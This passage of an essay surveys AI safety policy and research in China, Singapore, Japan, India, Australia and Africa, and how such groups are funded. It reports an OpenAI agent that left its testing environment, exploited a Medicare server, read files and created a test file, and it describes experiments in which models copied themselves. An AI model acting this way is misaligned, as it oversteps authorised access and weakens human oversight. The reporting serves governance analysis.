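Much of what foreigners know about these documents comes from Concordia AI, a social enterprise that Brian Tse founded in Beijing in 2020. It also evaluates models, though it can't make companies act on its findings. In July 2025 Concordia and the Shanghai AI Laboratory published a framework with "yellow lines" and "red lines" for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, deception and self-replication. In its first tests, the laboratory found no model past a red line. By May 2026, Concordia's *AI Safety in China* was reporting that safeguards against misuse were improving but loss-of-control safety was stagnating.

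Zeng Yi, of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, has warned of human extinction from AI more openly than most Chinese scientists. Zeng runs the Center for Long-term Artificial Intelligence and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and signed the 2023 statement that mitigating this risk should be a global priority. In July that year, Zeng told the UN Security Council that humanity had not yet given superintelligence any practical reason to protect people.

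Zeng proposes "co-alignment", in which people and AI systems gradually shape each other's values until they can live together. The idea is appealing if humans will eventually be unable to control a much more intelligent system anyway. But nobody knows how to check whether an AI really cares about people or has only learned to act as if it does. Co-alignment is also hard to reconcile with the official demand that AI "always" remain under human control, because humans would have to change too.

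China's national network is the China AI Safety and Development Association, launched around the Paris AI summit in February 2025. It links existing bodies, including Zeng's Beijing institute, CAICT, Tsinghua University and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, and represents China in talks with foreign AI safety institutes. Its name pairs safety with development, as the 2023 initiative did. The association gives foreign scientists a point of contact, but it can't require companies to submit models for testing.

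### Singapore, Japan and India

Singapore has good relations with both superpowers and has used them to bring rival scientists together. In April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries, including researchers from American companies and Chinese universities, met there to agree on research priorities. The resulting Singapore Consensus divides the work into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after deployment. It argues that competitors can safely share some results, much as aircraft makers share information about accidents.

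A new edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), followed in July and has a separate section on assessing loss-of-control risk. Scientists in Beijing and Berkeley can therefore work from the same list of priorities. But a research agenda does not settle whether a government should spend money on extreme risks before retraining workers.

Researchers in Japan founded the AI Alignment Network (ALIGN) in 2023. ALIGN takes extreme risks seriously and helped bring foreign researchers to a technical AI safety conference in Tokyo in 2024. One of its founders, Hiroshi Yamakawa, studies how humans might live alongside a superintelligence they can't control, an interest similar to Zeng's. The Japanese government, by contrast, passed an AI law in 2025 that mainly promotes research and use, and has no fines.

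India put access and jobs first. It hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, where "safe and trusted AI" was one of seven themes, along with skills, inclusion and sharing computing power more widely. More than 80 countries and international organisations, including the United States and China, endorsed a voluntary declaration. India's own guidelines from November 2025 list loss of control as a risk, but one of their principles is "innovation over restraint". Most people in India have gained little from AI so far, so delaying its spread would certainly deprive them of benefits. A longtermist would reply that an AI takeover would also harm Indians, and that India could spread existing models widely without wanting more dangerous ones.

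### Australian campaigners and the AI Safety Institute

Australian advocacy is closer in its ideas to that of Britain and the United States. Good Ancestors' *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission to the home affairs department, describes the group as a charity "dedicated to improving the long-term future of humanity". The group coordinates Australians for AI Safety, which started in July 2023 with a letter to the responsible minister, Ed Husic. According to *Australians call for AI safety to be taken seriously*, the letter's first request was that the government recognise catastrophic and existential risks from AI.

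Before the 2025 election, the campaign made more specific demands, calling for a national AI safety institute and an AI Act with mandatory rules for high-risk systems, and published a scorecard of where candidates in each electorate stood (*Australians for AI Safety launches new election campaign*).

The Australian government announced the institute the campaign had sought on 25 November 2025. Greg Sadler of Good Ancestors called it "one of the key measures experts have been calling for" in Australians for AI Safety's *AI experts cautiously optimistic about Government's AI Safety Institute announcement* (2025). The campaign probably deserves only part of the credit, since Australia had already signed the Seoul Declaration on AI safety in May 2024.

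Australia's National AI Plan of December 2025 relied on existing laws, such as those on consumer protection and online safety, instead of a new AI Act. *Keep Australians safe*, the plan's safety chapter from the Department of Industry, Science and Resources, says the government will build expertise on advanced AI "to inform when and how to respond".

Australia's AI Safety Institute belongs to the same department. It tests new models and advises regulators, but has no power to regulate. It also joins other countries' institutes in trials that check, for example, whether AI agents leak data or commit fraud. The assistant minister, Andrew Charlton, explained its work in a July 2026 speech in Sydney, *AI Safety Forum*. He separated everyday harms, such as unfair automated decisions, from frontier risks, and put misalignment "above all" among the latter. One of the institute's first projects studies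 what can go wrong when thousands of AI agents interact, even if each follows its own rules.

The legal scholar Kimberlee Weatherall welcomed the government's new interest but asked it to be more ambitious (*Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*, 2026). Charlton had told the forum that the time to deal with misbehaving AI was while it was "still confined to the testing lab". Nobody in Canberra knew then that an OpenAI agent had broken out of its testing environment and into a Medicare website less than a month earlier.

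### The Medicare breach

In the early hours of 19 June 2026, Australian time, OpenAI was running an internal agent without the usual safeguards and had asked it to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from documents tabled in parliament. The agent first failed to get private data from a government health institute. It then got the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service's server to carry out its instructions. It read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information.

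The slow response worried many people more than the stolen data. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs, but first told Australia on 10 September. It emailed an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff found the message about a day and a half later. The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute did not find out for another week.

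| Delay | Days | What might have shortened it |
|---|---|---|
| From the breach until OpenAI had recorded it | up to 54 | Live monitoring of agents during training and testing |
| From OpenAI's record to its email | at least 29 | A legal deadline for reporting |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 | A direct line for AI incidents |

A reporting deadline would have shortened the delay by less than half. Under a five-day deadline, like the one in the EU's code of practice for major cybersecurity breaches, the Australian government would have heard from OpenAI at least 24 days sooner. Monitoring agents while they run matters more, because a company can't report what it hasn't noticed.

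OpenAI apologised on 28 September and admitted that its models had accessed government websites "in ways they were not authorised to" (OpenAI's *How we will do better for Australia*, 2026). By then Prime Minister Anthony Albanese had raised the breach in a speech at the UN, and officials were checking whether it had affected three other government systems (Hollingworth, 2026). The government also ordered departments to review outdated computers (CNA's *Australia orders government technology stocktake after AI hack*, 2026).

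On 10 November Australia went much further, announcing a regulator and legal standards for every frontier AI company that wants to operate there. According to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), companies would need security controls at every stage of a model's development and would have to report "misaligned behavior" quickly. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) adds that the AI Safety Institute would test models independently, and that companies could face large penalties for refusing.

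The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review, though it kept the full report secret. One recommendation is to consider creating a "failure to prevent" crime. A company could be guilty if it had not taken reasonable steps to prevent harm done by its model, and prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone at the company intended the harm. This would close a gap, because it is unclear whether the June breach broke any Australian law.

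None of this is binding yet. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the recommendation on mandatory reporting, which is only that the government "consider" it. The legislation is due in 2027, and the government has not published the size of the penalties. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the people qualified to do the testing would come from.

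Good Ancestors and its allies had asked for an AI Act for years. The government declined in December 2025 but changed course within a year, after a breach that Albanese called minor in its direct effects. This is fairly good evidence for the view of PauseAI's leaders that a shock creates an opportunity for people who have already prepared. The shock might have produced a law without the campaign, but the government could offer independent testing right away because it already had an institute for it.

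### What middle powers could do

Australia, like Japan, South Korea, Canada and most of Europe, is a middle power in AI, meaning that it has no company at the frontier but still has some influence. The argument that such countries can reduce AI risk starts with what the leading companies need from them. This includes ASML's chip-making machines, fast memory (mostly from South Korean companies) and chemicals (many from Japanese firms). Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* adds robotics, industrial data and large markets, and advises these countries not to try to match the superpowers in everything. Chatham House suggests that a country make itself indispensable in one part of the supply chain.

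Much of this advice is about getting a fair share of the benefits. Forethought, a research group in Oxford, discusses a deal in which middle powers keep supplying the United States with chips in return for continued access to frontier AI. Such a deal would protect their economies but could speed up the race. To make a catastrophe less likely, middle powers would have to ask for safety measures in return, for example by selling chips only to data centres that accept inspections. Some advocates want them to go further and form a coalition to stop anyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence.

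Joint rules would make market access a stronger bargaining tool. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI company earns $60 billion a year, 1.5% of it in Australia, and that Australia's safety rules would cost it $1.5 billion a year. Leaving would lose it only $900 million a year, so it might well leave. If countries that provide 30% of its revenue adopted the same rules, leaving would cost $18 billion a year, and it would comply. But if those countries told it to stop training its next model, and it expected that model to be worth $200 billion, it would give up their markets and continue training.

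Chip supply looks like a stronger source of leverage, but it also has weaknesses. The light sources in ASML's most advanced machines come from San Diego, which gives Washington a say over exports. Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced chips, relies on American weapons for its defence. An embargo would leave companies with the chips they already have, and the threat of one may work only once. The Bennett School (2026) at Cambridge points out that when Japan restricted exports of chip-making chemicals to South Korea in 2019, South Korea responded by building up its own suppliers.

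The superpowers can also divide a coalition. AI Frontiers' *In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* describes how they could offer individual countries exclusive access to AI in return for resources or factories. The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reported closer scrutiny of data-centre approvals and of Australia's technology relations with the United States after the Medicare breach. Australia may not want to take that scrutiny very far because it depends on the United States for defence.

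Plans to halt the most dangerous AI research tend to start with the superpowers. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, which would limit the size of training runs and track chips to catch cheating. Middle powers could help a lot with tracking because the chips pass through their factories. They could also host talks, as Singapore does. On present evidence, they can probably get companies to accept outside testing and prompt reporting, but they can't stop the AI race by themselves.

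### Whether "loss of control" means the same thing

Most researchers in the core ask whether a few companies will build AI they can't control, and whether anyone can stop them. Australia's proposed regulator would ask much the same questions. Chinese regulators also supervise companies closely, but so far mainly over the content their models produce for the public. Governments also worry that somebody else will control the technology, a concern that gets less attention in the core. In Chinese policy, "controllable" often describes technology that foreigners can't cut off, so a "controllable" AI industry may still have models that don't obey people.

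"Loss of control" also has a broad meaning in official texts. TC260's second framework uses the same Chinese word, *shikong*, for the danger that knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons gets into the wrong hands. In English, most researchers would call that misuse or proliferation, since the state has lost control of people who still fully control the AI.

Chinese and Western scientists agree much more closely. In Beijing in March 2024, leading researchers from both sides, including Yoshua Bengio and the Tsinghua computer scientist Andrew Yao, signed a statement that no AI should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI contributed to Bengio's *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Chinese laboratories also test whether AI can copy itself. In late 2024 a team at Fudan University in Shanghai gave two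 open models the tools to act on a computer and told them to replicate. Meta's model made a working copy of itself in half of the trials and Alibaba's in 90%. The copies stayed on the same machine, well short of an escape, but the team had clearly set out to measure what the core worries about.

People could classify the Medicare breach in very different ways. OpenAI's agent ignored the limits of its task, but there is no sign that it resisted being switched off or had a long-term plan. Under the Chinese report on agents, the breach would count as unauthorised use of tools, an ordinary operational risk. Charlton would call it misalignment, and many people in the core would treat it as an early warning of something far worse.

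China, Australia and the United States could therefore all sign a treaty requiring only "controllable" AI without committing to the same thing. The scientists' sentence about copying is a safer basis for a treaty, because it describes something an inspector could test for. Governments would still have to agree on whose approval counts.

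## African research and the argument from global justice

Existential-risk research also raises the question of whose approval counts, because a small number of people in rich countries decide which catastrophes to study. *Democratising Risk* (Cremer and Kemp, 2021), the best-known criticism of this arrangement, came from two researchers at the core of the field, Carla Zoe Cremer of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Luke Kemp of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Researchers in Nairobi, Cape Town and Kumasi have since begun their own work on risks from AI, which gives some evidence of whether people elsewhere reach different conclusions.

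### The argument of *Democratising Risk*

Cremer and Kemp call the field's founding outlook the "techno-utopian approach". It combines transhumanism and a strong form of longtermism with total utilitarianism, the view that we should make the total well-being of everyone who ever lives as large as possible. Put as premises, their objection runs roughly like this:

- Judgements about catastrophe depend on values that people dispute.
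- A small, rich and mostly Western group makes these judgements.
- The people most exposed to the dangers have little part in them.
- The field's priorities may therefore be wrong, or illegitimate even if they are right.

Cremer and Kemp (2024) kept this argument in a later book version. Their clearest example of a disputed value comes from Bostrom, who in a 2013 paper counted a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. On that definition, a society that lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without much new technology would be in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war. Many people would call that society a success. The example is a weaker objection to the study of extinction itself, which Cremer and Kemp accept most people would want to avoid.

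They recommend studying the causes of catastrophe separately from the ethical question of which futures are good. This works for estimating how many people a virus would kill, but not for deciding how much a government should spend on stopping it, because that depends on whose lives count.

Cremer and Kemp's evidence that the founders' values are unusual is weaker than it looks. They cite a survey in which only 23.6% of philosophers favoured consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism. But no rival theory in that survey got much more than a quarter, and most of the philosophers worked at English-speaking universities. They also cite a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90% of them men, but the association's membership doesn't show who studies existential risk.

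The evidence that the group is narrow is much better. Researchers in the United States and Britain write roughly 60 to 65% of the research, but those countries have about 5% of the world's population, while Africa has about 19%. Experts aren't usually chosen to represent the population, but a narrow group matters more when it has power over other people, and Cremer and Kemp point out that a British prime minister and the UN Secretary-General have both used the field's ideas. AI companies now make more consequential decisions than any of these scholars, and they are at least as unrepresentative.

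Cremer and Kemp also think a more varied group would make better judgements. They cite research in which groups of diverse problem-solvers beat groups of individually better ones. Suppose the true chance of some disaster is 10%, and two experts who trained together put it at 14% and 16%. Their average is 5 points too high. A newcomer who says 3% is further from the truth than either of them, but brings the average down to 11%. If the newcomer says 30% instead, the average rises to 20% and the group does worse. Diversity helps when people's mistakes point in different directions, but with extinction nobody can check afterwards whether they did.

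Who is most exposed depends on the danger. After a nuclear war, it might be people in countries that import their food, whereas an AI that escaped human control could kill people anywhere. It is easier to show that poorer countries are absent from discussions of these risks. At one event, Brookings (2025) introduced a junior research scholar from Kenya's ILINA Program as "representing Africa", although the continent has 54 countries.

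Even if all the premises are true, the field's ranking could still be right, since, as Cremer and Kemp say, being unrepresentative doesn't make a view false. Legitimacy is a separate problem. A long pause in AI development might delay new medicines for people in Malawi, who have a claim to be consulted even if experts in Berkeley have the probabilities exactly right. Cremer and Kemp want ordinary citizens to deliberate on such proposals and approve them. Citizens' assemblies on climate change have recommended far-reaching measures, so the public wouldn't necessarily be timid, but no world assembly could make a government or an AI company obey it.

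One of their complaints, that leading authors preferred research on safe AI to stopping dangerous AI, is outdated. Some of the best-known people in Berkeley now argue for an international halt.

### Catastrophes that have already happened

Decolonial scholars, who study how colonial rule still shapes knowledge and power, argue that catastrophe is partly in the past, because conquest, slavery and epidemics have already destroyed the worlds of whole peoples. In German South West Africa, now Namibia, colonial troops killed up to 80% of the Herero and about half of the Nama between 1904 and 1908. Slave traders forced about 12.5 million Africans onto ships to the Americas, and nearly 2 million died on the way.

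A speaker on a University of Oxford podcast (2026) said that for many colonised peoples "the ending has already happened". The Potawatomi philosopher Kyle Whyte, quoted in Political Theology Network's *The End of This World Portends the Birth of a New One*, thinks some Indigenous peoples already live in what their ancestors would have called a dystopian future. Society and Space's *Racialization and Racism* adds that American stories of ecological doom blame a universal human frailty, which absolves particular people of responsibility.

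These events were not existential catastrophes as the field defines them, because humanity survived and kept most of its potential. Bostrom classes genocide as terminal but local. But as Cremer and Kemp complain, nobody has said how much lost potential counts as "drastic", so it's unclear how many peoples, languages and forms of government humanity could lose before the loss qualified as existential.

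The definition could also cover an extreme form of colonial rule, a permanent world empire ruled as a dictatorship that nobody could overthrow. The European empires came to control most of the world's land, but most of their colonies won independence within about 30 years of the Second World War. On this reading, colonialism was a smaller, temporary version of the lasting dictatorship that existential-risk researchers already fear.

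This history should change how researchers work. Conquest is one of the few precedents for people losing control to a better-equipped group with different aims. In Mexico, the Spanish relied heavily on local allies and were helped by smallpox, so anyone modelling an AI takeover should look beyond raw capability. The history also changes what counts as success. Samoans might not consider it a success if a refuge in New Zealand saved humanity and preserved technical civilisation while every Pacific island society died out.

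*Against Crisis Epistemology* (Whyte 2020) argues that people who carry out colonialism often defend it as a necessary response to a crisis, and that treating the crisis as unprecedented makes that defence easier. Cremer and Kemp have a similar worry about Bostrom's suggestion that some future technologies might be controllable only if everyone wore a tracking device with cameras and microphones. They cite a study of natural disasters which found that more people died where governments used more emergency powers, even after accounting for the size of the disaster. Badly run governments may be both more likely to use such powers and worse at saving people, so the powers may not have caused the deaths. But the finding is still a reason to ask for evidence before accepting drastic measures.

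Colonial atrocities such as the Herero genocide do not alter the chance that an engineered virus kills everyone. Such a pandemic would kill the descendants of both the Herero and the German soldiers who attacked them. Unlike past catastrophes, extinction would also leave no survivors or outsiders to remember it, rebuild or demand compensation.

### ILINA and the case for African safety tests

The ILINA Program in Nairobi is the African group whose subject is closest to the core of the field. Its coordinator, Cecil Abungu, trained as a lawyer in Nairobi and at Harvard, is doing a PhD at Cambridge and has studied traditional African thought about the long-term future, according to LawAI's profile. Sundaram and Mani found no African institution focused on global catastrophes, but ILINA's researchers have been publishing on catastrophic risk from AI since 2023.

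Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) argued in *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* that countries of the Global South (mostly poorer countries in Africa, Asia and Latin America) could affect whether AI causes a global catastrophe. These countries might host data centres used to train dangerous models, supply the workers whose ratings shape a model's behaviour, or have developers who modify freely available models. They could also bargain over treaties, as they did over climate change and drug patents. Abungu and colleagues asked readers to treat an AI catastrophe as plausible and didn't re-argue the case for it.

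The treaty argument is still the most convincing. AI systems now do some of the rating that human workers used to do, so a country that regulated those workers would have less influence over the models. The paper's main examples, India, Singapore and Brazil, are also all outside Africa.

In *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*, ILINA researchers Ireri, Abungu and colleagues (2026) argue that a model can pass a company's tests in California and still do great harm in Africa. They compare this with the World Health Organization's malaria campaign of the 1950s and 1960s, which used much the same strategy everywhere. The campaign succeeded in many regions but failed in tropical Africa, where the disease was more widespread and health services were weaker.

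The same thing could happen with AI. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a medical model gives dangerous advice once in every 1,000 consultations, or 10,000 times in 10 million. If hospital doctors catch 95% of these mistakes, 500 patients come to harm. If overworked staff in rural clinics catch only half, 5,000 do. A test of the model alone would give the same score in both settings. This is becoming a practical issue because OpenAI and the Gates Foundation announced a $50 million project in January 2026 to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics in Rwanda and other African countries.

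Ireri and colleagues also object to how companies define a severe risk. Anthropic and OpenAI set the threshold at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. ILINA's researchers keep the threshold for deaths but replace the dollar figure with 5% of a country's annual output.

| Country | Annual output (GDP) | 5% threshold | A $200 billion loss as a share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
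| São Tomé and Príncipe | $822 million | $41 million | about 24,000% |
| Kenya | $130 billion | $6.5 billion | 154% |
| United Kingdom | $3.6 trillion | $180 billion | 6% |
| United States | about $30 trillion | $1.5 trillion | 0.7% |

For Britain the new threshold is close to the companies' own, so the companies have in effect been applying a rich country's standard to everyone. A $10 billion loss in Kenya would be a national disaster, but it falls outside the companies' definition. However, a trillion-dollar loss in the United States would no longer count under the relative measure, which is odd. Using whichever threshold is lower would fix that.

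These thresholds are far below those for a global catastrophe. Ireri and colleagues chose them partly with African history in mind, including the crisis after Côte d'Ivoire's 2010 election, in which 3,000 or more people died. They count only sudden harm that would not have happened without advanced AI.

### Other groups in Kenya, South Africa, Ghana and Nigeria

Most African work on AI safety concerns harm that is already happening. The broadest statement is *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025), whose 25 authors come mainly from institutions in South Africa, Ghana and Kenya. It lists dangers including faked election material, police use of facial recognition in Uganda, mobile-money fraud in Ghana and dependence on Chinese and American companies. It also lists "loss of control", but in a passage about militants hijacking military AI and mercenaries using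 it without oversight.

Segun and colleagues found that only 26.8% of the African states they measured had done anything concrete on AI safety, accuracy or reliability, and that none had a dedicated safety institute. Kenya had nevertheless joined the international network of such institutes in 2024. They want an African institute, an annual African Union forum, public education, protection for the people most at risk, and an early-warning system with tests in more than 25 African languages.

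Testing AI models in African languages could also protect people far from Africa. Brookings' *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* notes that GPT-4 gave advice on committing terrorism when asked in Zulu, and anyone in another part of the world could have made the same request using translation software.

Research ICT Africa, a South African research group, is more doubtful about the core's forecasts. The group says in its *Submission on AI security risk in Africa and global governance* that advocates overstate what some AI systems can do and are too confident in predicting their effects. That was a fair warning about some products, but AI progress has since made it a poor reason to dismiss the larger dangers.

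Its researcher Liz Orembo makes a better point in *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms*, published by Tech Policy Press. She distinguishes model risks, such as deception or help with biological weapons, from deployment risks, which depend on where people use a system. A government that pays only for research on model risks will have little evidence about deployment risks, and may then conclude that they are small.

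Other groups mostly train people. In Nairobi, Strathmore University's technology-law centre runs an AI policy fellowship and had a significant role in Kenya's national AI strategy, according to CIPIT's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Policy Fellowship*. Qhala Trust's *Ethical AI Governance for African Policymakers* describes classes for senior officials in Nigeria, South Africa and Kenya in late 2025 and early 2026. In Nigeria, a pan-African fellowship took on more than 50 people in 2026, and the head of the national AI centre told them some of the damage from poor governance "could be colossal" (The Guardian Nigeria's *Over 50 pan-African fellows inducted to strengthen AI ethics and governance*). It is too early to tell whether this training has changed policy.

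ILINA's *JRF Areas of Interest (Governance Track)* lists seven subjects for its research fellows. Four of them (protection for whistleblowers, tests for misuse, AI agents and legal liability) would also suit a programme in Oxford. The other three are AI policy for African governments, the effect of EU law on the Global South, and the ways in which AI could cause severe harm there. Some researchers do both kinds of work. Abungu and the Cape Town mathematician Jonathan Shock, for example, co-wrote both the African agenda and ILINA's paper on safety tests.

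### What surveys say about priorities

The UN's Global Risk Reports come closest to comparing priorities between regions. But the 2026 survey reached fewer than nine people per country on average, too few to show what Kenyans or Ghanaians think, and the UN did not choose respondents to represent the public.

The World Risk Poll is much larger. In 2019 Gallup interviewed about 150,000 people in 142 countries and asked what they saw as the greatest risk to their safety in daily life. The most common answer was road accidents. This result is little guide to people's views on existential risk, since someone can worry most about road accidents in daily life and still want the government to prevent a pandemic.

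Surveys about AI mostly measure how much people trust it. *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI* (Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues, 2024) cites a 17-country study in which people in Brazil, China, India and South Africa trusted AI more than people in richer countries did. South Africa was the only African country in the study. The paper treats this trust as a weakness because people who trust AI may be easier for it to manipulate.

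A better survey would describe the same dangers to random samples in several countries and ask people to divide a fixed budget among, say, malaria, food reserves, engineered pandemics and AI. Asking them again after a day of discussion would show whether differences between countries came from values or from unfamiliarity with the subject.

### Whether wider participation would change the ranking

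Defenders of the core reply that extinction would kill the poor as well. Abungu and colleagues agree, and add that it would be especially unjust for people in the Global South to die from a technology that others built mainly to benefit themselves. They also note that many communities there traditionally value caring for future generations, so concern for the distant future is not only a Western idea.

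But a shared danger need not be everyone's first priority. Malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, around 95% of them in Africa. At that rate it would kill about 57 million Africans in a century. Africa has about 1.5 billion people, so a 3.8% chance of extinction would mean about the same number of expected African deaths. An African official who counts only African lives, and no future generations, could therefore put AI first if the chance of extinction from AI were 5%, and malaria first if it were 2%. Bed nets also work reliably, while nobody knows how to make superhuman AI safe, which favours spending on malaria when money is short.

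On this calculation, much of the disagreement is about probability, and a researcher's being African doesn't resolve it. Ireri and colleagues looked for forms of AI misalignment that would arise only in Africa and found none. They write that a system that learns to cheat on its goals will do so "whether deployed in Lagos or London". African conditions might expose the problem sooner, because they differ more from a model's training data. More African researchers could therefore greatly improve the tests for misalignment without changing its place as the top priority.

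The claim, sometimes made, that African researchers themselves put AI risk first is only partly true. ILINA's staff clearly take AI catastrophe seriously, but working on a danger does not mean ranking it above war or famine. The 2024 paper lists mass death and possible extinction last of six dangers, after economic decline, worse wars, lasting dictatorship, manipulation and the loss of local cultures. The order may mean nothing, but the other five would matter even if humanity were certain to survive. People who choose to join an AI safety programme are also likely to be worried about AI already. The ranking would be more persuasive if African epidemiologists or disaster managers reached it from their own work.

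## How far these groups depend on British and American funders and ideas

ILINA's researchers in Nairobi disagree with American companies about what counts as a severe risk, but some of their funding comes from the British and American core. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $369,000 for ILINA, routed through a charity in Berkeley. The fund gives away the wealth of Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian co-founder of Skype who also co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Its evaluators that year included Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge and Nate Soares, a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. ILINA can be seen as part of a separate tradition or as a branch of the core, depending on whether we look at its money, staff, concepts or choice of topics.

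### Four tests of independence

The grades below are rough estimates of each group's independence from the core in money, staff, concepts and topics. A group is independent in money if most of its income comes from outside the core, and in staff if its leaders did not come up through the core's institutes or effective altruism. It is independent in concepts if it could explain its work without the core's definitions and estimates, and in topics if it chooses dangers, or parts of them, that the core ranks low or ignores.

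| Group | Money | Staff | Concepts | Topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existential Risk Observatory | No: mostly core funds | Yes: founder came from Dutch environmental protest | No: largely Ord's ranking | No: AI first |
| Simon Institute | No: small Swiss grants, large core ones | No: founders ran an effective-altruism group | Partly: existential risk in the UN's language | No: now frontier AI |
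| ORCG | No: core funders pay for its AI work | Partly: some leaders also worked at Cambridge, Epoch or ALLFED | Partly: the core's risks, Latin America's disaster systems | Partly: AI and pandemics, but also food |
| Boyd and Wilson's New Zealand group | Unclear: philanthropic donors | Yes: a consultant and a public-health professor | Partly: refuges came from the core | Yes: diesel, shipping, local food |
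| Global Challenges Foundation | Yes: Swedish endowment | Yes: based in Stockholm | Partly: planetary boundaries, but also the core's terms | Yes: no chapter on loss of control over AI |
| ILINA | No: large grant from Tallinn | Partly: Nairobi team, coordinator at Cambridge | Partly: its own damage threshold, the core's account of misalignment | Partly: AI, but in African conditions |

None of the six passes every test. The Global Challenges Foundation comes closest, because László Szombatfalvy endowed it with about 500 million Swedish kronor, roughly $75 million at the time. It could therefore drop its chapter on AI in general just as the core was moving towards AI. An endowment also protects a foundation from useful criticism, since it has no outside funder to ask why it left something out.

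A group can start with a question from the British and American field and move on to a different one, as Boyd and Wilson did when they went from studying refuges for humanity to studying New Zealand's diesel supply. The Existential Risk Observatory has stayed closer to that field's questions and differs from it mainly in its methods.

The choice of groups makes dependence look more common than it probably is. Groups that appeal for money on effective-altruist websites leave a public record of their finances, and are also the most likely to need British and American money. The Kyoto school and Heidelberg's centre for apocalyptic studies have university backing and little reason to make such appeals. They would look more independent on most of the tests, though they might not call their subject existential risk.

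### The documented grants

The other big funder is Open Philanthropy, a San Francisco grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. Its largest documented grant to any of the six groups went to the Simon Institute. It listed that grant under risks from advanced AI, although Open Philanthropy's *Simon Institute for Longterm Governance general support* describes the institute as a think tank for global catastrophic risks. Open Philanthropy's *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales AI policy work* records a smaller grant to the Observatorio for research and diplomacy in the EU and Latin America. According to the EA Forum, the Simon Institute also received money from the Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

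| Recipient | Funder | Sum | Year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon Institute | Swiss government's international law division | CHF 50,000 | 2021–22 |
| | Geneva Science-Policy Interface | CHF 30,000 | 2021–22 |
| | FTX Future Fund | $820,000 | by July 2022 |
| | Survival and Flourishing Fund | over $380,000 | by July 2022 |
| | Open Philanthropy | $1,461,194 over two years | undated |
| | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $400,000 | 2025 |
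| ORCG | Open Philanthropy | $110,000 | undated |
| | Open Philanthropy, listed by Good Ventures | $212,510 over two years | October 2024 |
| ILINA | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $369,000 | 2025 |
| Singapore AI Safety Hub | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $336,000 | 2025 |
| The Future Society | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $336,000 | 2025 |
| Center on Long-Term Risk | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $200,000 | 2025 |
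| ALLFED | Survival and Flourishing Fund | $30,000 | 2025 |

The Swiss grants, which paid for a project on governing existential risk and for the pandemic exercise in Geneva, make up less than 3% of the Simon Institute's documented funding. But they are evidence that a government outside Britain and the United States will pay for this work. Foreign money has also supported work in Britain, including the Finnish-funded Oxford report of 2017.

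The Existential Risk Observatory has received money from Tallinn's fund, from the Long-Term Future Fund (a fund for small projects run by effective altruists) and from the Brussels group now called the Centre for Future Generations. Barten called the sums relatively modest and said in November 2024 that the Observatory had enough money left for about five months. It was offering to organise a debate for around $20,000 or write a treaty paper for $18,000. Tallinn's published list for 2025 does not include the Observatory.

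### The pull towards AI

Juan García Martínez of ORCG sorted Tallinn's 89 grants by subject in *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025). Many groups do several kinds of work, so he averaged a low and a high estimate for each subject. AI received about $29.4 million of the $34.2 million, or 86%, and biosecurity got 7%. All other catastrophic risks got an average estimate of $161,000, less than half a percent, with a range of $30,000 to $292,000. The low estimate is the size of ALLFED's grant. Berkeley's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares works, got $1.6 million, ten times the average estimate for those other risks combined.

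García Martínez had a stake in the result, because ORCG and ALLFED both need money for food research. But the list of grants is public, and reclassifying a few groups would not change the result much.

The Simon Institute is the clearest case of a group that changed its subject. According to Digital Watch, it moved from catastrophic risks in general to AI in 2023, giving as its reason that AI is one of the most consequential technologies of our time. It now describes its work as frontier AI diplomacy, which includes briefings for UN missions in English and French and live demonstrations of what AI can do.

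ORCG tried to keep working on risks other than AI but struggled to fund that work. In 2023 the group, then called Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, reported that its main fundraising had failed and that private donors were keeping it open. It wanted $87,000 to cover the next six months. By November 2024 it had money for AI, but JorgeTorresC, JuanGarcia and Bas (2024), in *Don't Let Other Global Catastrophic Risks Fall Behind*, warned that most of its planned work on pandemics, food and risk management would probably stop without new donors. They listed six projects, including a study of Brazil's food supply and an exercise for Argentine officials, that would together have cost between $280,000 and $435,000, about as much as Open Philanthropy's two AI grants to the group. That December ORCG said it had funding for its AI work through 2025, with Longview Philanthropy, a London-based adviser to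 large donors, paying for some of its work on the EU's AI Act.

### Funders' preferences or a changing risk

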